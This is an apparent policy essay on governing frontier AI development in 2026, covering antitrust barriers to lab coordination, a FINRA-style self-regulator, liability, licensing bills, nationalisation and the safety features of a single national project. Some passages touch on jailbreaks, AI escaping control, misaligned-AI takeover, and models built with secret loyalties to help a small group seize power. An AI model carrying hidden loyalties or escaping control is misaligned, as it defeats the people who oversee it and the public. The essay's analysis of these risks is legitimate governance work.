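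So the two sides are partly talking about different acts. Hanley, Rao and Lehane have the better argument about safety talks, and Amodei has the better one about binding limits on speed, which matter most for pacing. Between these cases the law is uncertain, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny can deter even plainly beneficial collaboration. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. The Justice Department has since considered new guidance, and companies can already ask it whether it would challenge a specific plan, but neither the guidance nor its answer would bind private plaintiffs. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that the existing statute on joint research offers only partial protection.

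David Sacks, who chairs the president's science advisory council, rejected the whole request in September. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. He wrote that they should stop pretending to need a cartel, a regulatory approval process or evaluators to police competitors who were not even at the frontier.

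Sacks is right that each company can slow down by itself, but the benefit lasts only as long as its lead. He proposed that the two companies "agree not to build" superintelligence. The Sherman Act may forbid such an agreement, and a presidential adviser's supportive post would not protect the companies in court.

Companies therefore depend on the government for a binding slowdown, but only weakly for most other cooperation. Even for a slowdown, they need the government only to remove a legal obstacle, not to run the scheme. Congress could pass a narrow exemption once, without creating a new agency. But somebody would have to make sure that companies used the exemption only for safety, and not to fix prices or shut out newcomers.

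### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

The hardest case to classify is a plan that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in summer 2026. The plan is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, checks whether they comply and punishes those who don't. The industry funds FINRA through fees, and a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

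In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a similar body for AI, funded mostly by the industry. It would set benchmarks that define a "Frontier-class" model and test such models for dangerous abilities in areas like cybersecurity and biology, as well as for signs of deception. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough. Less capable models, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

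TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the board would have an independent majority and that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly endorsed the plan. Amodei preferred a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with legal power to block unsafe models. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed the FINRA model among ideas for legislation, though they too would prefer a new expert agency.

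Whether such a body is private or public depends on what happens to a developer that refuses to take part. In the voluntary stage, the developer would lose some prestige, which Hassabis hopes will be incentive enough. In the compulsory stage, it would lose access to the American market. Only the state can impose that penalty, so the body would then rely on public power, even though its staff and money would still be private.

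Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises law professor Kevin Frazier's argument that private experts know more about AI than the government and can act faster, but that earlier self-regulators failed in recurring ways and the constitution limits what the state can delegate. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision. A FINRA for AI that could ban models would probably also need a public supervisor.

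The plan is therefore poor evidence that central coordination can be avoided. Even in the voluntary stage, one body would set standards and check compliance for all frontier developers, which fits the weak form of the claim. In the compulsory stage, developers would also need the body's permission to deploy their models, which comes close to the strong form within the US market. Many developers would still build models. The body would have no clear way to make Chinese developers submit theirs, though it could keep untested models off the American market.

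FINRA conducts thousands of examinations a year, but a bill in Congress would transfer its rulemaking, examination and enforcement powers to the SEC, as The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reports. Critics call FINRA costly and opaque. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026) concludes from financial history that self-regulators can be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Steele also wants to avoid a system that favours established companies.

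### Liability and insurance

Sacks thought that product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, already gives AI companies a strong reason to be careful. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that regulation protects the leading companies because an audit costs a small company about as much as a large one, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does.

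Liability is in some ways a better counterexample than the accord. It carries penalties, and because many courts hear cases from many victims, it needs no body above the developers to license models or approve research. The courts belong to the state, but none of them decides who may build frontier AI. California has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, and plaintiffs in a separate class action argue that the agents' autonomy is no excuse. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

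But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one percentage point. It saves society $10 billion on average, so it is worth taking. But a company with assets of $100 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves the company only $1 billion on average, which gives it a financial reason to skip the precaution.

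Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster would want to inspect developers and charge less to those that took better precautions. Competing insurers could therefore do some of a regulator's work without a central inspectorate. In the example, the company's assets and insurance together would need to cover more than $200 billion before the precaution paid for itself. Insurers would struggle to price a kind of disaster that has never happened, and a single failure that hit many clients at once could bankrupt them. A law would also have to make the insurance compulsory, because the least careful developers would be the least likely to buy enough.

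Lawsuits can also take years, while a company may be tempted to cut corners for a lead that might last only months. Courts can make developers pay for stolen data, broken computers and perhaps a damaged power grid, but if an AI system permanently escaped control, there might be no courts or claimants left.

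## A national regulator over competing developers

Courts act after harm has occurred, so many people want a public regulator that can act before it does. Several companies would keep building frontier AI, and one national body would decide whether each new model may go ahead. This arrangement centralises permission, and usually also standards and some of the checking.

### From reporting duties to bans

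Rules of this kind differ in how much they leave to the developer. A quick test is to ask what happens if the regulator does nothing.

| Rule | What the developer must do | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | The developer can release the model |
| Mandatory testing | Let outsiders test the model first | The developer can release it after the tests |
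| Licensing | Get approval | The model stays off the market |
| Ban | Not build the system at all | The system stays illegal |

A law that requires testing and lets a regulator block models that do badly is close to licensing. The two still differ when tests are inconclusive, because a regulator with only a veto has to show that the model is too dangerous, while under licensing the developer has to show that it is safe enough.

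### One model from training to recall

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. An invented model called Heron illustrates how the regime might work, with some additions Amodei made in November.

Heron will use more compute than the law's threshold, so its developer must assess the risks before training starts and again before its own staff use the model. The second assessment is required because even an unreleased model can do damage. Outside testers then examine Heron in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring on the other three dangers sooner. The testers may work for a government agency or for private firms that the government authorises and inspects.

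Suppose they find that Heron refuses to help with a dangerous pathogen, but that a skilled person can get round the refusal in two days. The regulator blocks the release and gives its reasons. It may consider only the four areas, so it cannot block Heron just because officials dislike the model's political answers. The developer appeals to a judge, arguing that models already on sale give the same help. It loses, strengthens the safeguards, passes a second test and releases Heron. Three months later a user finds another way round the safeguards, and the regulator orders a recall until the developer has fixed the flaw.

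Recall works because Heron runs on computers that its developer controls. An open-weight model could not be recalled this way, so only the decision before release would matter.

The export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models in June 2026 amounted to a recall without any of the earlier steps. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the episode began when Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing the models, and the government imposed the controls. Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time, so it cut off everyone. The White House at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get round the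 safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. It dropped the controls on 30 June, but the Commerce Department reserved the right to revisit the matter.

A licensing law would give the government more power in some respects, but it would also add a published standard, independent tests and a route of appeal, all of which were missing in June.

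### The law in December 2026

No American law requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies design classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. One clause prevents officials from using this part of the order to justify compulsory licensing. Because the tests cover only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside the scheme.

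Trump was due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns (BGR Group, 2026). PBS quoted Trump as saying he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China.

Officials finished the review framework in August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it appears to cover only closed models and that several officials share the review work, with no single agency in charge. Developers were to submit models almost ready for launch. A review at that stage would have missed the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing.

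California, New York and Illinois have gone further on disclosure, with laws that require frontier developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a consensus emerging around such published safety frameworks. But a company can publish a framework without following it. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with the California law and kept a separate policy of its own, and worries that any developer could meet such requirements on paper.

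The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace would be about $2 billion. But the Commission does not license models before release, and a company that kept a dangerous model for its own use in California could avoid the European market altogether.

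### Two essays and a ban

On 30 November Amodei published five principles for a federal law covering only companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets them out:

- Developers would assess risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
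- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could block models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

Amodei did not propose values for those levels. He wanted the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they had obeyed the law.

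The waiting period is the newest idea and would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Suppose the first generation of a model takes 120 days to build and each generation halves the time needed for the next. Ten generations would then take about 240 days, and the last three would take less than a day each, leaving people no time to examine them. With a 60-day wait after each of the first nine, ten generations would take about 780 days if research stopped during the waits. The real delay would be shorter because older models could continue to help with research. In Gould and Bostock's model, which makes more realistic assumptions, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days.

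Amodei proposes a wait at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Altman and Brockman would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

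The two companies agree on much, including that capability should not advance faster than safety, but they differ on who decides. Altman and Brockman rely on shared standards among developers and give governments no specific role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the two men do not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, because the company calculates them with internal code.

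OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an authority that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict deployment, and suggested that individual countries could begin the work. OpenAI's leaders now propose less, but their plan may still need government involvement because antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing on a capability limit.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prohibit superintelligence rather than pace its development. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*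 reports that Casar replied to Amodei's November essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts.

A ban leaves officials less room for favours because they have no approvals to sell or trade. But somebody must still judge which systems it covers, and the objection in Reason's title is about this judgement. A broad list of precursors would ban models already on sale, while a narrow one would let a developer legally get very close to superintelligence. The new department would have to test models much as a licensing agency would.

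### Congress

On 29 September, while the heads of AI companies were at the White House for the signing of the Joint Commitment, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would make review compulsory. He asked for unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can stop (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), and Ted Cruz objected.

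Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a bill under which an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department would set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. Cruz complained that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal standard that dealt with the patchwork of state laws.

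Despite Cruz's objection, other Republicans support some regulation. On the same day, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for compulsory testing before release. Two weeks earlier, Senator John Kennedy, also a Republican, had tried to pass a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models, but fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Senators from both parties had also been negotiating a law that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), but the talks had stalled by the end of September.

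In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill in June that would require audits twice a year and suspend for three years state laws on how companies develop models. Each violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so a single fine of that size would be about 0.5% of its daily revenue. A regulator's power to stop a release would worry such a company far more.

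Trahan's later FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license independent organisations to assess developers. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a developer meets the standard if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard could be very loose. If a model's anticipated benefits were worth $10 trillion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a literal reading would allow a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the assessors counted only the benefits beyond those of models already on sale, say $100 billion, the limit would be 0.1%. How the assessors count benefits could matter more than who does the testing.

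Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Warner's party will then be able to schedule a full debate and vote, so a single objection will no longer block a bill. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the publication Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. A compromise might combine Warner's compulsory review with limits on state laws, which Cruz wants but Amodei opposes for laws on frontier safety.

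### Capture and the cost of compliance

Sacks accuses the two leading companies of wanting an approval process to police their competitors. This would be regulatory capture, in which companies get a regulator to serve their own interests. Capture is plausible here because the companies know more about the technology than anyone else, and the largest can afford the most lobbyists.

Compliance also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. If tests, audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on them. A company with $500 million spends 4%, and one with $50 million spends 40% and probably gives up.

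The House draft would address this part of the problem by placing its main duties only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before it had many customers, and a developer that gave its weights away might never reach the threshold. A threshold based on capability or training compute would match the danger better. Public money could then pay to test a small developer's model.

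Even with exemptions, large companies can influence the rules that everyone else will face later. The secret August framework illustrates this risk, though it involves no licences. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and smaller developers told Nolan that customers might prefer "government-approved" closed models. Publishing the standards and letting outsiders challenge them would make such influence harder.

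Officials can also misuse a regulator. An agency with power over every new model would give them more opportunities for the kind of retaliation a court found in Anthropic's case. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants several developers in order to keep power dispersed. Amodei's limits on the grounds for blocking a model would help, as would the judges Cruz wants. Still, the government would hold less power than if it also built and owned the models, because companies it had wronged could sue and keep their technology.

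### Delay

Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden. Developers who cannot predict a decision may avoid projects that would have been safe and useful.

How much a review slows AI depends on whether it delays development or only release. Warner's 45-day review would delay each release, but a developer could work on its next model in the meantime. Customers would get each model about 45 days later than they otherwise would, and the delay would not grow from one model to the next. Since every American developer would face the same wait, none would gain on another. Chinese developers could gain up to 45 days in the market, but Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months.

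A wait before models can help with research slows development more, because each generation adds to the delay. The rule is meant to slow that process, but opponents who think faster AI research is safe, or that the delay would let China overtake, will see this as a loss.

Customers lose more from unpredictable decisions. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that in August five Democratic senators, including Warner, warned that sudden restrictions could drive buyers at home and abroad to Chinese open-weight models. The senators concluded that testing needs a basis in statute. Thierer's criticism of secret rules is good evidence for their view, though he would probably prefer no approval process at all.

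### Whether the state knows enough

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation and found that its most important requirements depend on methods that do not yet exist, including ways to evaluate severe risks and standards for outside audits. A regulator relying on poor tests might approve a dangerous model, and the public would trust the approval.

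Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information they need. He adds that a rigid list of requirements in Anthropic's own safety policy could direct 95% of the effort to things that turned out to matter little, while missing some of the biggest risks. A law that fixed the tests in 2027 could have the same fault by 2028. Letting the agency change its tests would solve this, but it would give officials more discretion and developers less certainty.

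The government could build on existing agreements. Since May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models, according to EY. The government could also license private testers, as Amodei and Trahan suggest. Competing testers might find different faults, but if developers chose and paid them, the most lenient would win the most business. An agency could avoid this by assigning testers to developers itself.

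Better tests will take time, and developers will keep producing new models in the meantime. This strengthens the case for requiring developers to prove safety, since under a veto system any gap in the science makes release more likely. But under licensing, the same gaps would lead the regulator to hold back some harmless models.

### The race and the weakest link at home

A national regulator answers much of the race argument for the developers it can regulate. If every company must wait, none loses its place by waiting, and the regulator can stop a company that cheats without relying on rivals to punish it. But the rule has to cover research inside companies, because if it controls only releases, developers can still race to build more capable models in private and use them to build the next ones. Warner's bill, which provides for access 45 days before release, would leave much of this private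 race untouched. Amodei's November proposals would cover it, provided that evaluators could see what a company was using its newest model for.

The weakest-link argument depends on how good the tests are. Five developers that each pose an independent 1% risk of catastrophe pose a combined risk of 4.9%. A regulator that prevented four in five catastrophes would reduce this to about 1%, the same as for one unregulated developer. That is a demanding target, and failures of regulation would not be independent, because tests that omit a danger would miss it at every company.

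Adding three foreign developers that the regulator cannot reach, each with the same 1% risk, raises the total risk to 3.9%, compared with 7.7% if nobody regulated any of the eight. Regulation at home therefore roughly halves the total risk, and about three-quarters of what remains comes from abroad. A government can keep untested foreign models off its market, but it cannot stop people elsewhere from using them, and its citizens can download published weights. It can also restrict the supply of chips, which would slow foreign developers but not make them more careful.

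A developer could also need permission from more than one body. Under Amodei's plan, a US state could refuse a model that the federal government had approved, and the European Commission can already restrict a model in the EU market. Regulators with separate vetoes over release could each protect their own population without any one of them deciding for the rest. Training is different, because only a government with power over the laboratory or its data centres can stop it. A US state could do so, but the company might move the work elsewhere, so a binding limit on the pace of American research probably has to be federal.

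Even a federal limit would be hard to keep for long if foreign developers did not slow down too. Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat with fewer American advances to copy, but even at half their former pace, they would close a twelve-month gap in two years while American research stood still.

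## A single national project or national laboratory

Some people want the government to take charge of building advanced AI, rather than only regulate the companies that build it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project so that America would reach AGI before China. Many of the proposals made in 2026 aim instead to stop a few rich people from owning the technology and its profits.

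A national laboratory centralises development only if other developers stop. If the state trained its own frontier model while OpenAI and Google carried on, it would add one more developer. In *Build AI by the People, for the People*, the security expert Schneier supports a "public option" of this kind, a publicly funded language model that small businesses, nonprofits and individuals could build on. A single project would also have to absorb the companies or cut off the resources they need.

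### Degrees of state control

| Form | Who owns the developer | What the state can decide | Can several developers remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Private investors | What it buys, and on what terms | Yes |
| Public-private partnership | Private investors | What the shared programme works on | Yes |
| Equity stake | Investors and the state | Whatever its votes and board seats allow | Yes |
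| Veto share | Mostly private investors | Whether certain decisions go ahead | Yes |
| Control without ownership | Private investors | Who gets compute, and for what | Only if the state allows it |
| Full nationalisation | The state | Everything | Only if the state runs several laboratories |

Contracts can give a government more control over a company than they seem to. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) gives the example of defence companies such as Lockheed Martin. The US government usually owns none of their shares, but it is their main customer, places its own staff in their factories, decides who gets security clearance and can limit foreign ownership.

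The Trump administration has also taken stakes in many companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 deals by October 2026, worth about $30 billion. Analysts think many of the deals have structures with no tested legal basis. In its largest investment in a chip company, the administration paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel but got no board seat. Trump told TIME that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic too, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI has suggested a 5% stake, which would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it is seeking. OpenAI says it wants the public to share in AI's gains. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises other possible motives, such as pleasing Trump or winning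 government contracts.

A veto share, or golden share, lets its holder block certain company decisions, however small its stake. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a veto backed by a much larger stake, acquired through a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The government would get votes and equal representation on each board, so that it could block harmful decisions, and the public would get the dividends. With half the votes in every leading company, the government could slow all of them at once without merging them or passing a licensing law, so control over AI development could be centralised even while several companies continued to build it.

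An owner loses money when a company delays a model. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives the government a reason to help the company grow. A half stake would be worth $1.5 trillion, so if delaying a model cut the share price by a tenth, the public would lose $150 billion, or about $440 for each American. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) adds that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in its own decisions on restricting OpenAI's models.

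Public ownership has critics on the left and the right. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is designed to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that a new owner would not change this. Meyerson (2026) warns that nationalising a company is much easier than putting it under genuine public control, and attributes Trump's deals to his need to control everything around him. David Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto czar, replied to Sanders that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" (Lichtenberg). One of Sanders's reasons for public ownership is that AI companies used people's creative work without paying for it. Reason (2026) objects that seizing shares would give the money to the government, while lawsuits could compensate the creators.

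A president might gain control of frontier AI development without the government taking ownership of any AI company. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a literal reading of the Defense Production Act lets the government decide where essential supplies go and make companies accept defence contracts. If it sent nearly all advanced chips to one project, nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether a president could do this without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed.

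Full nationalisation has supporters too. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further than Senator Sanders's half. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, support nationalisation if investors turn away from the companies, a condition that Anthropic's record share sale in November did not meet. Even Sam Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

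### The Genesis Mission

The US already has a national AI programme, the Genesis Mission, that people compare to the Manhattan Project. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it through its national laboratories. The programme is building a shared platform of computers, data and AI models to speed up scientific discovery, and it pays teams to work on problems of national importance.

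FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to their models. The mission's consortium has grown from about 40 organisations in July to about 70.

Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee recommended at most about $468 million for work related to the mission. That sum would cover a little over four days of Anthropic's compute spending at its recent rate. The combined $7.5 billion from agencies and companies is about 15% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

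The mission uses AI for science. It leaves the building of frontier models to the companies and relies on them for models and computing power. This shows that the government can organise a large national effort around AI without merging the developers. It is little evidence of how well a merged project would work, because nobody has tried to turn the mission into one. But if Congress will not pay for a modest programme, a president who wanted a single project would probably need the companies' own revenue and chips.

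### Racing at home and with China

Forethought's comparison of one Western project with several is still the most careful available. Forethought argues that merging American developers would end the race between their companies, though teams inside the new project might still compete. It also thought that regulation could probably control the worst effects of competition, and that rivals do some good by examining each other's systems and publishing safety research. If so, a merger would remove only the danger that remained after regulation. Two years later, Congress has still not required approval for frontier models, which makes the case for merging somewhat stronger. But if the government cannot regulate several projects well, it may also run a single project badly.

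The effect on the race with China is less clear. A merged project could pool the developers' chips and move faster, and a larger lead would give it more time to slow down later, when the danger was greatest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 28% of the compute of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025, so merging all five would have given the new project about 3.6 times OpenAI's compute. With spending on compute growing three- or fourfold a year, that is a one-off gain equal to about a year's growth. The gain may be smaller, since much of the compute serves customers.

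China could respond to an American merger by merging its own projects. If America led by nine months and a merger saved it six, its lead would grow to fifteen. If China then merged its developers and saved eight months, the lead would shrink to seven, less than before either merger. Forethought also notes that China might try to slow America down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A project that politicians had created to beat China might also be harder to pause, however large its lead.

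Bureaucracy could slow the American project as well. Forethought lists this among the reasons a merger might not increase the lead. One critic replied that the slowdown would be the main benefit, because it would leave more time to make AI safe. He pointed to research on fusion power, where governments concentrated their money on one reactor design and progress slowed for decades. Another critic said that progress was slow because the necessary magnets and materials did not yet exist. Even if the first critic is right, bureaucracy also slows safety research, so it is a poor substitute for a deliberate pause.

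Critics also argued that a single project would be easier to stop. Fewer people would have to agree, and researchers who saw a warning sign could investigate it without worrying that a domestic rival would overtake them. This is an advantage over unregulated competition. A regulator that could halt every American developer would provide much of the same benefit, though it would have to convince more people that the danger was real.

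### Theft of model weights

Anyone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them with, and the government's security agencies would probably help. According to a RAND report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, without government help it may be impossible to keep determined states from stealing weights.

One critic used probabilities to argue for merging projects. If spies have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project, they might have only a 33% chance against each of three, because they must divide their effort. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. To bring the overall chance down to 50%, each of the three projects would have to cut its risk to about 21%.

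Forethought gives two reasons why the single project's risk might be higher than it first appears. China would have a stronger motive to attack it, and might start earlier, before the defences were ready. The project might also be very large. If three laboratories with 100 employees each became one project with 1,000, spies would have more people to recruit.

Another critic thought the comparison should be between equally capable models. These would be equally useful to a thief whoever built them, so better security at a single project should make theft less likely. The Forethought researchers replied that the merger itself would show China how much America valued AGI, and that China would then try harder to steal a model's weights, whatever the model's capability.

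Both sides are guessing about how China would react. The argument for government help with security is stronger than the argument for a merger, because the government could protect several projects, or refuse to let a company train a frontier model until it met a high security standard. One of the Forethought researchers guessed that the government could give two to five projects strong protection. If it could protect only one, that would be a serious reason to merge, and Forethought lists this among the findings that would change its view.

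### How one project could lead to lasting control by a few

Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. A coup normally needs soldiers to obey orders, officials to keep working and police to deal with protesters, and any of these groups can refuse. Bostrom notes that AGI could automate much intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work. A coup would then need fewer people, so fewer could stop it by refusing.

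A lone project with close ties to the president would make such a plot easier. The people who ran it could give its models secret loyalties, so that the models appeared to serve everyone but favoured a small group when it mattered. Without rival companies, fewer outside experts would be able to find such a loyalty.

A group that seized power this way might keep it for a very long time. Dictators usually depend on people who can strike, desert or change sides. If AI systems did those people's work and were loyal to the group, ordinary resistance would be much less effective.

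The Manhattan Project shows how few people might know about a secret national project. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and even they learned very little about it. Vice President Harry Truman did not find out until President Roosevelt had died. A similarly secret AGI project could become extremely powerful before most elected politicians had a chance to object.

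Having several developers does not remove the danger, because one of them might pull far ahead and a few companies already hold a great deal of power. Fierce competition could also make a secret loyalty easier to hide, because a chief executive could use the race as an excuse to skip checks. The merger therefore adds most to the danger if the alternative is several similarly strong developers that the government oversees but does not run.

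Forethought's tentative verdict against a single project depends on how likely different disasters are. Forethought puts the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. Suppose a single project would halve that risk but raise the risk of permanent dictatorship by six percentage points, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 8%, the project removes four points of risk and adds six, so it does net harm. If the takeover risk is 30%, it removes fifteen and adds six, so it is worthwhile. People who agree about how a single project would work can therefore disagree about whether to create one if they estimate the takeover risk differently.

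One of the Forethought researchers later became more worried about races. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six, which supports some consolidation but not a monopoly.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US should create a single project. She assumes that the government has already put one under its direct control, and proposes seven features to make it safer:

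1. Information escalation. Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. An emergency channel copies CRITIC, the US system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff can also dissent anonymously through a representative.
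2. Pause protocols. Any member of the technical staff can have a training run halted at once, but longer pauses need approval from more senior people. The president can order a halt too.
3. Board oversight. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, decides whether the project may train larger models or use new ones in its research. Before each major step, the technical teams must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the step is safe enough.
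4. Audit and risk monitoring. Internal auditors look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
5. A geopolitics division. It tracks foreign progress and plans for crises, including threats of war, stolen weights and an attempted coup by people inside the project. It works apart from the developers, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.
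6. A verification project. A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are keeping a future agreement on AI, such as controls built into chips.
7. A plan for automated research. The board limits how much authority AI researchers have and how much they can speed up the work. If research moved 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it.

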